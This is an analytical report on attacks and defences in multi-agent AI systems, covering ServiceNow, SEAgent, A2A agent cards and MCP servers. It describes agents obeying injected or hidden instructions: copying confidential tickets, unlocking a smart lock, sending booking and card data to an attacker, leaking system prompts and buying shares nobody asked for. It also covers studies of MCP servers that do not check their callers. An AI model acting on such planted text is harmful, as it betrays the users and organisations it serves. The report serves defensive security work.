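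AppOmni states that these attacks succeed only when tools run without supervision. Whether supervision stops them depends on how carefully people read the approval requests. An administrator who approves fifty harmless updates in a morning may well approve a harmful one next, and approving them all takes up much of the time the agents were supposed to save. Supervising only the tools that change records or send data out reduces the number of requests. ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent* (2026) describes an agent that works roughly this way. It fetches and displays a record, then waits for approval before making changes. In Costello's attack, this approach would have shown the confidential ticket to the administrator, who was allowed to see it, and paused before copying it.

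Customers should also check that nobody has turned on a system property that makes a workflow's tools run autonomously, whatever their individual settings. ServiceNow says this property is off by default.

The other main recommendation is to divide agents into separate teams, each with only the agents that one kind of task needs. If the categorizing agent had been in a team without the Record Management agent, the Orchestrator would not have found a helper and the copy would have failed, however persuasive the hidden text was. This makes separation more reliable than either Guardian or oversight by a tired administrator. The drawback is that agents can no longer call on agents in other teams when an unexpected need arises, and somebody has to assign each new agent to a team instead of accepting the default.

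Separating the agents still leaves a gap, because the Record Management agent can read tickets as well as change them. If an administrator asked it about the attacker's ticket, it would read the hidden instruction directly, without being recruited by another agent. AppOmni acknowledges more generally that an attacker can still use an injected instruction to misuse whatever the agents in the team can do.

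AppOmni also recommends monitoring agents for actions that do not fit the original request, and announced AgentGuard for this purpose on 19 November 2025. It should be easy to notice when an agent asked to summarize a ticket also updates it. But a single update is enough to leak the record, so an alert after that update comes too late to keep the record confidential.

### A search agent and a smart lock

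All these measures restrict what agents can do or which agents can work together, but none of them records that the request to open the confidential ticket began as text written by an outsider. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that tracks where such requests come from.

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation broadly. An agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action outside the smallest set of tool calls and messages between agents that would fulfil the user's request. By this standard, Costello's agents escalated their privileges when they opened the second ticket, because summarizing the first did not require it, even though the administrator was allowed to open both. The definition captures what went wrong better than an access list can. But Ji and colleagues concede that nobody has a list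 of the necessary actions in advance, so any practical defence has to approximate it.

Their main example with several agents takes place in a home. A user installs a third-party web browser application that comes with a search agent, whose developer has hidden an instruction in its system prompt. The home also has a trusted agent that controls a smart lock, which the search agent has no access to. Each time the user asks for a web search, the search agent first sends out a request to unlock the front door, and the lock agent unlocks it.

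Ji and colleagues carried out this attack on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which every agent receives every message. They also confirmed it on the standard version of AutoGen and on AIOS-MetaGPT, where agents message each other individually, so the attack does not depend on broadcasting. In a variation closer to the ServiceNow case, the search agent is benign and the instruction is in material it retrieves from the web. Even if the lock agent verified that the request came from the search agent, it would still open the door. With remote agents from other organizations, the sender's identity would also need proof.

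The team also got past three existing defences for single agents. The most instructive case is CaMeL, which plans its sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text can influence it. A homeowner asked it to let their daughter in, using the identifier in a recent message. An attacker had added a different identifier to that message, and CaMeL followed its original plan but granted access to the wrong person.

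### Rules about where information has been

The proposed defence, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which a system-wide policy governs every action in addition to the user's or program's own rights. SEAgent's rules concern the route information took to reach a tool.

Before the agents start work, each tool receives five labels. Two record what the tool acts on (the local system, an external service or a physical device) and whether it reads, writes or executes something. The other three record how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is personal, and whether that output is trustworthy or "unfiltered". Agents and databases receive similar labels for trustworthiness.

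While the agents handle a request, SEAgent builds a directed graph of the information passing between users, agents, tools and databases. Before each tool call, it checks the path to that tool against its rules, starting with the most specific. The first matching rule determines whether SEAgent allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call.

One of the team's four rules blocks any route from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, no matter how many other agents lie between them. In the smart-lock example, the route runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool. The search agent is unverified and the unlocking tool is highly sensitive, so the rule blocks the route, regardless of how the request is phrased or whether it would deceive the lock agent's model. If the instruction comes from a web page rather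 than from the search agent itself, a different rule blocks routes from unfiltered external content to tools that make significant changes.

SEAgent clears both the graph and the agents' working context after each request so that an old web search can't make an unrelated task look suspicious. When a new request needs earlier material, a separate memory component retrieves it and restores its origin to the graph, so a hostile instruction keeps its label in later requests.

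Whether these rules would have stopped Costello's attack depends on how the administrator labels the tool that reads tickets. The rule on injected text covers tools that read from external services. Tickets are in the company's own database, so an administrator might reasonably label the tool "local", and then the rule would not apply. If the administrator labeled it "external", SEAgent would block the copy, but it would also block legitimate work in which an agent reads a ticket and then updates a record, which is a large part of what help-desk agents are for. The company could have the rule ask the user instead of blocking. This would amount to supervised mode for suspicious routes only, which is probably better than supervising everything.

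CaMeL's problem with the daughter's identifier is harder to solve with such rules. The unaltered message and the altered one take the same route to the same tool, so a rule about routes must treat them alike. Rules can also check the details of a tool call, for example by accepting only certain identifiers, but then the homeowner has to know the right identifier beforehand.

### Protection, false alarms and overhead

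Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that puts each tool in its own compartment under a central planner. They tested attacks with two standard benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and measured false alarms on legitimate tasks from a third, API-Bank.

| Measure | Unprotected agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks: harmful action (InjecAgent) | 7–22% | 0% | 0% |
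| Successful attacks: data theft (InjecAgent) | 43–46% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful attacks: poisoned database (InjecAgent, extended) | 50–80% | 43–55% through the planner, 3–6% through a compartment | 0% |
| Successful attacks: all AgentDojo cases | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| False alarms: tasks with one tool | – | 5.3% | 0% |
| False alarms: tasks with two tools | – | 18.3% | 0% |
| False alarms: tasks with three or more tools | – | 5.9% | 5.1% |

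The zeros are impressive, but the rules fit the tests rather closely. The data-theft cases in InjecAgent all send the stolen data by email, and one of the four rules blocks email after an agent has read sensitive personal data. An attacker who knew this would try another channel, where only the more general rules apply.

The figures also cover only injected text and poisoned databases. The team found no large collection of test cases for attacks between agents, the kind that resembles the ServiceNow case, so it worked through the smart-lock example instead. That example shows how the rule operates but not how often it would fail.

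The rules depend on accurate labels. The team had a language model propose the labels and people correct them. Agreement between the model and the human reviewers was 0.95 overall but only 0.77 on sensitivity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For instance, the model rated a tool for opening web pages as low in sensitivity, while the reviewers rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. An error like this can keep a rule from applying to a tool it should cover. The labels also stay fixed while the system runs, so an agent that becomes untrustworthy keeps its good label until someone changes it.

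SEAgent raised only two false alarms, both when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. This would prevent these false alarms, but because anyone can edit Wikipedia, it would also reopen the attack route the rule was meant to block.

The overhead varied with task length. Checking the rules took less than a hundredth of a second on average, and almost all the overhead came from the memory component. On API-Bank's short tasks with one tool, SEAgent with memory took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8 and used about 35% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Its accuracy across all tasks fell from 73% to 68%, which the team calls a modest difference, but on tasks that needed two tools it fell from 74% to 50%.

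SEAgent did better in longer conversations among several agents. In simulated travel planning with nine agents and mortgage applications with five, it used 32% and 39% fewer tokens than an unprotected system, because its memory component passed on only the relevant history. It also met more of the goals, 74% against 72% in travel planning and 63% against 52% in the mortgage tasks. However, the simulated tools had no real data behind them, so the researchers could not label the tools and did not enforce the rules. The simulations therefore did not measure how often SEAgent would interrupt legitimate cooperation between agents, which a company with a busy help desk would most want to know.

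## The Agent2Agent protocol: how one agent knows another

In Costello's ticket test, both agents ran on one company's platform, which found the helper. A2A connects agents that different organizations build and run, so the calling agent has to establish for itself who the other agent is and how far to trust it. According to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026), Google gave the protocol to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open software projects, on 23 June 2025. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that more than 150 organizations adopted it in its first year. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a list that the directory APIs.io maintains, counts 421 providers that publish an agent card, but only 258 of them conform to version 1.0.

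### Agent cards and the choice between them

The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every A2A server to publish an agent card. The card must include a name, a description, a version, at least one address, the formats and features the agent supports, and a list of skills. Each skill must have a name, description and tags, and may include sample requests. The provider's name, the authentication methods and any signatures are optional. The agent's owner writes the whole card, and the parts that matter most for choosing an agent are ordinary prose.

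A client can find a card at a fixed path on the agent's web domain, in a catalogue, or at an address a developer entered beforehand. Ghumare points out that A2A has no standard registry and doesn't give skills fixed meanings that a program could compare. The client therefore needs either a routing table or a language model to match a task to an agent. Suppose Dana's calendar agent has cards for three agents that offer to handle expense claims. A routing table would name the company's own agent. A language model would pick the agent whose description sounded most suitable, relying only on information supplied by each agent's owner.

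When the two agents converse, the remote agent may assign the conversation a context, an identifier that groups related messages and tasks. Agents may use the context to keep a history and feed that history to their language model, and later tasks in the same context can build on earlier ones. Each agent's developer decides when the history expires.

A task can also pause in a state called "input required" while the remote agent asks for more information, for example when a user asks for a flight without naming a city. The remote agent can therefore write to the client several times before it delivers anything.

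### What A2A authenticates

A2A relies on standard web security to establish identity. Under the A2A specification, a server must authenticate every request using the methods it has declared, and must check what the caller may access on every operation, though it can set its own access rules. The specification recommends that the client validate the server's certificate, which shows that the client has reached the intended web domain. Encryption is mandatory in production.

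Both checks concern the two programs at the ends of one connection. A message has a field for the sender's role, but this records only the message's direction. The role is "user" for anything sent from client to server and "agent" for anything sent back. When the calendar agent writes to the expense agent, its message is labeled "user" whether Dana typed the request, the model composed it or a stranger planted it in an invitation.

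In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Rachel Neriya Schifter reports that her team at Eon, a cloud data company, put three specialist agents behind A2A and found that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking. Developers can add that identity from outside the protocol, for instance through token exchange. The team would choose A2A again.

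If a remote agent needs another credential or a person's approval partway through a task, it can move the task to a state called "authorization required". If the client is itself an agent working for someone else, it can pass the request further up the chain. The specification recommends sending the credential directly to the agent that needs it, because a credential passed back down the chain is exposed to every agent along the way. Ghumare adds that the state alone does not authorize anything, and that a credential obtained during one pause does not automatically cover later messages.

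### How a signed card works

A2A allows owners to sign their cards but does not require it, and it only recommends that clients check a signature before trusting a card. Signing works as follows:

1. The owner puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, so that any program that processes the same card gets the same text.
2. The owner computes a signature from this text with a private key. The signature goes into the card, along with an identifier for the key and, optionally, a web address where clients can find the matching public key.
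3. The client gets the public key from that address or from its own store of trusted keys.
4. The client puts the card it received into the same standard form, leaving out the signature, and checks the signature against it.

If somebody has changed the card, for example by replacing the agent's address, the check fails. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. Whether the client can tell who that holder is depends on where it got the public key. An attacker can create a key pair, sign a card with the private key and publish the public key at the address the card gives, and the check will succeed. Ghumare therefore treats the signature as protection for the card's integrity and leaves the client to decide separately whether to give work to the organization behind the key.

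Ghumare still ranks checking signatures first among security measures, because "an unverified card is a URL a stranger chose for you". Verifying the signature doesn't remove this risk if the signing key belongs to a stranger.

Developers have to set up these checks. In AG2, a framework for building agents, signing a card and checking a signature are separate and both opt-in, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a trimmed version of the card whose only fields are name, description, addresses, version and skills. It has no field for signatures, so an application that receives only this version cannot check one itself.

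### Cards that win tasks or redirect data

In 2025 a consultant at SpiderLabs, a security team at LevelBlue, tested what happens when an agent's owner lies on the card. *Agent In the Middle* describes a host agent, which serves the user and hands out tasks, with four dummy agents to choose from. One repeated text, one reported the weather, one converted currencies, and the fourth was a rogue. The rogue's card described it as good at everything and included an instruction to prefer it for every task.

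The consultant asked for the value of one pound in dollars. In its written reasoning, the host's model called the currency agent the most appropriate choice, but it then picked the rogue agent because of the claim about priority in that agent's card.

The test put one question to one model, and the dummy agents returned fixed answers. It shows that a false card can lead the host to choose the wrong agent, but not how often this happens. The scenario also assumes that the attacker has broken into one of the agents or added a new one to the host's list. Because of the false card, the host then sends this agent tasks it would not normally receive. The attacker can collect the data in those tasks or return a slightly wrong exchange rate, which the user may not notice.

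The rogue agent's card combined an instruction with an exaggeration. A filter for prompt injection might catch the instruction, but the exaggeration is harder to catch because honest owners also describe their agents favourably. A routing table that sent currency questions to the currency agent would have made both ineffective.

The test equipment maker Keysight went further and used a card to make the host send data elsewhere. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) simulates a hotel booking with a host agent and a remote booking agent, whose card contains hidden instructions in its description. The attack has five steps:

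1. The host fetches the cards of all its remote agents and stores them, before any user has asked for anything.
2. A user asks for a hotel room and supplies a name, a city, dates and payment card details.
3. The host builds a prompt for its language model from the user's request, the full text of every stored card and a list of the host's tools.
4. The model produces a plan that first sends the whole booking to an address chosen by the attacker, and then passes the task to the booking agent as usual.
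5. The host carries out the plan.

Every action in the plan used a tool the host was allowed to use. One of these tools could send data to any web address, and another could run code. The host could not have carried out the extra step if it had only been able to pass tasks to the addresses on its agents' cards.

The danger is greater in one respect than the example shows. A dishonest booking agent would have received the booking anyway, because the task was meant for it. But the host put every stored card into the prompt, so the card of an agent unrelated to the task could probably have had the same effect. Unlike the rogue agent in the SpiderLabs test, that agent would not need to be chosen for the task. Cohen's *One Agent to Rule Them All* places the weakness at the same point, where text from an outsider's card enters the delegating agent's instructions.

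theorydelta's *A2A Agent Card Skill Descriptions Are an Unprotected Injection Surface* (2026) attributes a 100% success rate to Keysight's test and repeats the figure in its headline. Neither Keysight's own article nor its reprint, Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning*, reports a success rate or a number of trials. The article describes a single booking, then introduces a feature that simulates the attack in CyPerf, Keysight's testing product. The figure is therefore poor evidence of how often such attacks succeed. theorydelta also acknowledges that the rate might not apply to hosts that process a card's text before showing it to the model.

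theorydelta's examination of the software is more useful. It found that A2A's Python toolkit, in version 0.3.25, passes descriptions on to applications as plain text without cleaning them, and that the specification does not ask for any cleaning. Each developer thus has to decide whether the model sees the raw card.

### Hidden turns in a session

In October 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described "agent session smuggling", an attack that begins after the client has chosen an agent. The client sends an ordinary request to a malicious remote agent, which sends back messages containing its own instructions before it answers the request. The user usually sees only the answer.

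Unit 42 demonstrated this with a financial assistant that served the user and consulted a malicious research assistant. In the first demonstration, the user asked for their investment portfolio and profile, then for a briefing on the AI market, and the financial assistant passed the briefing request to the research assistant. The research assistant replied with a series of seemingly harmless questions. In answering them, the financial assistant gradually revealed its system instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. Its log contains 17 entries between the original request and the final answer, all from the hidden exchange.

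The second demonstration began with a similar request for news. This time the research assistant sent additional "processing requirements", and the financial assistant used its trading tool to buy 10 shares the user had not asked for. The user also received the expected news summary. For this attack, the research assistant had to know that the trading tool existed, which the first demonstration had shown how to find out.

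Palo Alto Networks says its research "does not reveal any vulnerability in the A2A protocol itself". It says the attack exploits the trust between agents and could work under any protocol that retains context from earlier turns. The company had not seen the attack used outside its tests.

This assessment is largely right. The client had meant to call the research assistant, so an identity check would have succeeded. A broker that verified the user would also have accepted the order, because the user was entitled to buy shares. The attack is therefore one of the failures in which every service correctly identifies its caller but the agent follows instructions in someone else's text. The protocol does make the attack easier, because it gives remote agents a standard way to request more input and leaves each client's developer to decide which requests to refuse.

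Palo Alto Networks considers MCP less exposed, because MCP servers usually keep no history and do not run on a language model, so they cannot adapt their instructions as the conversation develops. It also rates the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents. However, the ServiceNow ticket test showed that agents under one administrator can still act on an outsider's text.

The company mainly recommends having the user confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model cannot influence. This would probably have stopped the share purchase, but it would have done little in the first demonstration, where the financial assistant disclosed everything in conversation and took no action that would normally require approval.

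Another proposal, context grounding, is to record the purpose of the original request and end the session if the remote agent strays from it. If the user asked for news, an order to buy shares is clearly outside that purpose. A question about which companies the user has invested in is harder to classify, because a good research assistant might ask it too.

### Measurements of trust between agents

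The demonstrations by SpiderLabs, Keysight and Unit 42 do not establish how often these attacks work. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, measured success rates on the A2A project's own sample software. Their system had a host and three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they adapted it to travel, healthcare and finance. Of their six attacks, two only tie up the system with stalled or circular tasks. The other four exploit what one agent accepts from another:

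| Attack | Counted as successful if | Success rate | With a filter at the host's entrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike card | The model fails to pick the genuine card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Hidden functions | The system does not notice that an agent does more than its card states | 100% | Not tested |
| Link to internal data | A remote agent opens the link and returns the data | 100% | 23–48% |
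| Script in a document | The document reaches the client with the script in it | 100% | 91–94% |

For the lookalike test, the team gave a model one genuine card and ten altered copies. The rate is an average over several models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, with Grok 4 doing best. The models did slightly better than chance, since a blind guess would miss the genuine card 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time.

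That may not reflect a weakness in the models, because the copies differed from the original only in small details, and it is hard to tell which is genuine without already knowing the right name or address. Newer models may detect more, but they can't recover information that the card does not contain.

The 100% rates also need careful interpretation, because the sample software probably had no component that compared an agent's behaviour with its card, so the hidden functions were bound to go unnoticed. Their effect on harmless tasks is more informative. With one such agent in the system, the score on these tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. For the script, the team counted a success once the document reached the client, whether or not a browser would have run the script.

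In the link attack, a user gives the host the address of a file that only the remote agent can reach. The host forwards the address, and the remote agent opens the file with its own rights and returns the contents. Li and colleagues describe the host as a confused deputy, although the rights used here belong to the remote agent. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, the filter in the last column, helped most against this attack because an internal address is easy to recognize. It had access only to the traffic between the user and the host, which may be why it helped so little against scripts from a remote agent.

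Neither the tests by Li and colleagues nor the demonstrations by Unit 42 isolate the trust that a model places in another agent. To do that, researchers would have to give the same model the same harmful requests from a user and from an agent, and compare how often it refused. Palo Alto Networks cites a study for the claim that developers often design agents to trust their collaborators by default. Unit 42's results fit this claim, but the model might have answered the same questions no matter who asked.

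### What a signature can stop

Li and colleagues think the remedy belongs mainly in the protocol. They argue that the key failures persist despite filters, and they want a version of A2A that cryptographically binds each agent to its identity and abilities. So far, only the signed cards exist. The table assumes the best case, in which every client checks signatures and accepts only keys from owners it knows.

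| What goes wrong | What the signature shows | Does it stop the attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone alters a genuine card | The text no longer matches | Yes |
| A stranger publishes a lookalike card | The key does not belong to the known owner | Yes |
| An owner exaggerates an agent's abilities | The owner made this claim | No |
| An owner puts instructions in the card | The owner wrote them | No |
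| An agent has functions that its card omits | The owner published this description | No |
| An agent adds hidden turns to a session | Nothing, because it covers only the card | No |

In the first two rows, the client does not know which agent it is calling, which is the reverse of the unverified caller problem. Signatures are a good remedy for this. In the other rows, the client knows exactly which agent it has reached, but the agent or its owner is dishonest.

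Palo Alto Networks acknowledges that verified credentials such as signed cards do not prevent an attacker from subverting a trusted agent. It also says they create a tamper-evident record of all interactions, but this overstates what a card's signature does, because a record of the messages would need its own protection.

A break-in like the one SpiderLabs imagined falls between the two groups. If the private key is stored on the same machine as the agent, an intruder can rewrite the card and sign it again. If the owner keeps the key elsewhere, the intruder can alter the card but cannot produce a valid signature for it. The intruder could still leave the card unchanged and misuse the tasks sent to the agent.

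Outside testing would give better evidence of an agent's honesty than a signature, but an agent can behave well during a test and change later. Li and colleagues propose monitoring agents while they run and flagging behaviour that does not match their cards. This could catch an agent that reads files it has no declared reason to read, if the monitor can see the agent's actions. A client in another organization usually cannot see them, because A2A shows it little beyond the card and the messages.

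Companies can reduce their exposure without judging anyone's honesty by following theorydelta's advice to accept only agents on an approved list and to give the model a short structured summary of each card instead of the owner's prose. The approved list removes some of the flexibility A2A is meant to provide, because a client can no longer find a useful new agent by itself. The summaries have smaller drawbacks, but someone has to write them, and a model that writes them would have to read the raw cards first.

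These measures limit which agents a client encounters and how much the agents' owners can influence the client, but not what a chosen agent does with the data it needs for its work. For example, a hotel booking agent must receive the guest's name and dates, and the client cannot check what the agent does with them afterwards.

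## A study of whether 6,137 MCP servers check their callers

A signed agent card helps a client recognize the agent it is calling, but an MCP server needs to identify its caller. In March 2026, Huang and colleagues published a study of the code of 6,137 MCP servers. They judged that 2,846 (46.4%) would act for callers who had no permission of their own. Among the servers the study classified, the share is nearer 53%. The study did not measure how many of these servers a stranger could reach.

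### One approval, any number of callers

Huang and colleagues call the fault "caller identity confusion". After a user authorizes an MCP server once, the server keeps the permission and uses it for anyone who can send it a request. An attacker does not need to steal a credential or get past a login.

Suppose Dana's office runs one MCP server for its Slack workspace. Dana approves access, the server stores her token, and her agent summarizes a channel. Later, a contractor's agent asks the same server for the messages in a private channel. If the server checks only that it has a working token, it fetches the messages with Dana's token, and Slack records the request as coming from her account.

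Some MCP servers make no check and carry out every request that arrives, including the contractor's. Others check once, for example at start-up, and store only the fact that the check succeeded. Only a safe server would keep the contractor out, because it ties each permission to the caller who obtained it and confirms on every call that the request comes from that caller.

A server can reasonably store an approval, because an agent that needs forty tool calls to finish a job would be useless if Dana had to log in for each one. But the server must also record whose approval it was and check that the next request comes from the same person.

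Huang and colleagues think MCP servers are especially prone to get this wrong because a language model stands between the user and the server. In an ordinary web application, the part the user logs in to passes her identity to the parts behind it, which can check her rights on each request. An MCP server receives a request after a model has chosen the tool and filled in the details. The model often runs at another company, may keep nothing between requests, and may never have received the user's identity. Even if the model supplied a name, the server would have no good reason to trust it. Developers therefore often have the user log in to the server directly, and the server reuses the result for later calls.

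This explains the habit, but the habit is avoidable. The host application, not the model, sends the request, and the host can usually identify the logged-in user. It can attach an access token without passing it through the model, as MCP's authorization rules provide for protected servers on the web.

### Finding the checks in the code

The sample came from two public collections of MCP servers and included 2,421 projects in Python and 3,716 in JavaScript or TypeScript. About two-thirds were tools for software developers. Most were little known, and 85% had at most 50 stars on GitHub, a code-hosting site where users give stars to bookmark projects they like.

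The team built a program called MCPAuthChecker, which works in three stages:

1. It finds the tools that each server offers. This is harder than it sounds, because MCP servers have no standard place in the code where a tool begins. Some link a tool's name directly to a function, while others assemble their list of tools only when they start. The checker covers seven ways of registering a tool and looks for the point where an incoming request sets the tool's own code running.
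2. From that point, it follows the chain of function calls to any sensitive operation, such as running a system command, opening a file, contacting another service or controlling a device. Along the way it records what kind of authorization the code uses, whether the check happens once or on every call, and whether the result depends on who is calling.
3. Where the code contains a check but leaves its effect unclear, the checker starts the server and calls the tool. If the sensitive operation succeeds without a login prompt or a refusal, the checker treats the tool as usable under the permission already stored.

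The live tests are necessary because a stored permission changes as a program runs. Two servers can contain nearly the same line of code, "continue if authorized", but differ in whether the authorization belongs to the current caller.

However, the live test, as Huang and colleagues describe it, does not compare two callers. A server that correctly recognized the tester from an earlier call could give the same result as one that accepts calls from anyone. The team also used no real credentials or access tokens, so a live call to an outside service such as Slack seems unlikely to have succeeded.

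To measure the checker's accuracy, the researchers inspected 100 projects by hand, half in Python and half in JavaScript or TypeScript, with 630 tools in total. Recall is the share of real items that the checker found.

| What the checker looked for | Recall, Python | Recall, JavaScript/TypeScript | False positives, Python | False positives, JavaScript/TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 94.1% | 100% | 7.4% | 8.0% |
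| Authorization checks | 92.3% | 90.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Sensitive operations | 94.0% | 96.0% | 9.0% | 8.0% |

The checker thus missed 7.7% of the authorization checks in Python projects and 9.9% in the others. Missed checks can make a safe server look unsafe, and falsely reported checks can do the reverse. The false positives among tools were mostly helper functions that resembled tools. The Python figures for tools are slightly inconsistent. The checker reported 338 tools, and a recall of 94.1% means that about 302 of them were real, which would put the false positives at 11% instead of 7.4%.

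These numbers are respectable for such varied code, but they measure the parts of the analysis separately. Huang and colleagues give no error rate for the final verdict on whether a server would use one caller's permission for another, and the headline figure depends on that verdict.

### The share that failed

The 46.4% figure is the 2,846 insecure servers divided by the 6,137 projects collected. The detailed results list only 2,554 secure servers, which brings the number classified to 5,400. Of those, 52.7% were insecure. The other 737 projects have no result, and the paper does not explain why. The checker may have found no tools in them or failed to analyse them.

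Dividing by 6,137 treats all 737 as secure. If all of them were insecure, the share would be 58.4%. The range for the whole collection is therefore 46% to 58%, before allowing for the checker's errors, and 53% is the better single figure.

The insecure servers fall into three groups. The first group has no check and carries out any request. The second authorizes once and reuses the stored result. The third checks while running, but relies on whatever is in memory or checks only some calls. The numbers of classified servers below were calculated from the study's counts and percentages.

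| GitHub stars | Servers classified | Insecure | No check | Single check | Incomplete check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 4,626 | 2,401 (52%) | 1,094 | 181 | 1,365 |
| 50–100 | 316 | 192 (61%) | 78 | 23 | 117 |
| 100–500 | 334 | 181 (54%) | 74 | 26 | 116 |
| 500–1,000 | 58 | 29 (50%) | 16 | 6 | 14 |
| Over 1,000 | 66 | 43 (65%) | 17 | 6 | 27 |
| All | 5,400 | 2,846 (53%) | 1,279 | 242 | 1,639 |

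The counts for the three kinds of failure add up to 3,160, which is 314 more than the number of insecure servers, so some servers must be counted more than once. This is presumably because one server can offer several tools that fail in different ways. One faulty tool may be enough to make a whole server count as insecure.

The study's main theme is servers that check once and then reuse the result for everyone. This was the rarest fault, found in 242 servers, or 4.5% of those classified. According to the study's abstract, most MCP servers rely on lasting authorization, but even if every incomplete check were a reused one and no server appeared in both groups, the total would be 1,881 servers, or 35%.

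The 1,279 servers with no check fit the definition less well. Huang and colleagues write that missing authorization alone does not cause the confusion, and some of these servers may have no user's permission to misuse. For example, the checker treats a tool that fetches a public weather forecast as sensitive because it makes a network request, but a stranger would gain nothing by using it. Other servers in this group are more dangerous than the definition suggests, because a tool that runs commands on its owner's computer can do great harm without any stored token.

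Of the 66 classified projects with more than 1,000 stars, 43 were insecure, so a high star count does not assure a company that a server checks its callers. The group is too small to prove that popular servers are worse than obscure ones, and popular projects may offer more tools, each of which is another chance to fail.

The differences between kinds of server are modest. Analytics and monitoring servers did worst, with 62% insecure, followed by security and testing tools at 60%. Cloud tools and databases did best, at 46% and 47%, which contradicts the paper's claim that most servers in every category are insecure. The three developers with the most servers also had the most insecure ones, because they publish so many. Only about a third of their servers failed, which is better than average.

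### Slack messages and cloud bills

Huang and colleagues illustrate the stored-permission problem with two servers, one for Slack and one for billing data from AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Each logs in with a powerful credential at startup and uses it for every tool call. Anyone able to call the Slack server could read messages or post them under the legitimate account, and anyone able to call the AWS server could find out what a company uses in the cloud and what it spends.

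In two further examples, the servers did not check their callers. The first was a server with a code-management tool that an attacker could use to run any command on the machine. The second was a group of servers that controlled a browser or the mouse and keyboard, so a caller could operate a program as a user would, including clicking the confirmation meant to require a person.

The severity of the Slack case depends on how the operator runs the server. The project's instructions (*slack-mcp*, in a version from October 2026, after the study) describe two set-ups. When the server runs on a user's own machine, it holds the Slack token. When it runs elsewhere on the network, the example has each client send its own Slack tokens when it connects. A stranger without tokens could not then reach Slack through the server, unless the operator had also stored tokens there. The instructions also recommend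 a token with limited rights that acts under a separate bot identity, and they offer a read-only mode. These measures would reduce the damage an unauthorized caller could do, but they would not help the server identify one.

The cloud-billing example fits the study's attack better. Glama lists a server that matches the example by name, the *AWS Cost Explorer and Amazon Bedrock Model Invocation Logs MCP Server*. The listing includes instructions for running the server on a rented cloud machine while the client runs on the user's own computer. The server then needs its own AWS access, and its safety depends on who else can connect to that machine. By contrast, AWS designed the MCP servers in its own open-source collection for local use only.

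### Who can reach the server

The study assumes that a legitimate user has already authorized the server and that the attacker can send it requests remotely. Without such access, a remote attacker can't exploit an insecure server. The method could not tell which servers offer this access, because the checker sent requests to both local and web servers through a proxy, a program that relays requests. The team ran everything on its own machines and tested no server in actual use.

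Many MCP servers run only on the user's machine and communicate with the host application through a direct channel called stdio. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) notes that remote networks cannot reach a server run this way. This was the usual arrangement when the protocol was new. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025), the source of one of the two collections, found that 339 of 341 MCP clients supported stdio in August 2025 and only 95 supported the newer web connection.

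The missing check matters much less for a local server. The operating system already determines which program started the server, and a hostile program running under the same user account could often read the stored credential itself. A better check on callers also wouldn't help if injected text misled the host's own agent.

Some servers run on the user's machine but accept web connections instead of using stdio, which can expose them to outside attackers. The login company Auth0 warns of DNS rebinding, in which a web page makes the visitor's browser treat an address on the visitor's own machine as part of the attacker's site. The page can then send requests to an unprotected MCP server on that machine. If a server accepts connections from its entire network, every other machine on that network can also reach it.

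In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sent each one MCP's opening message. They confirmed 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone without requiring a credential.

That figure is similar to the 46.4% in the code study, but neither confirms the other. Zhou and colleagues tested whether a server in use required any credential at all. A server that passed could still mistake one admitted caller for another. This is a particular concern for the 2,312 servers that relied on a fixed token or key, because a server cannot use a shared key to tell which person is calling.

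Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests or demonstrations that gave access to nothing sensitive, but one was a customer-management server that a company had meant for internal use and had mistakenly left without authentication. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

In his own measurements from July 2026, Padilla also found that most servers did not use OAuth. The share was 91.8% of 414 internet-facing servers, compared with about 70% in the sample by Zhou and colleagues. Some of the servers without OAuth may have required a fixed key, so 91.8% is not the share without any authentication. Across the 640 servers whose existence he confirmed, Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run system commands without access control. Such counts soon go out of date, since 41.6%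 of the servers in one scan had disappeared three days later.

The problem also affected the MCP server from Grafana, which makes software that companies use to monitor their systems. The server has been downloaded more than 1.9 million times. *Valid, But Never Issued* (Fogel, 2026) reports that the security company Pillar Security could use the server's tools over a network without any credential. The server required a session identifier, a value that links the requests in one conversation, but it checked only the identifier's format, so a caller could make one up. The server then used its own stored token to contact Grafana.

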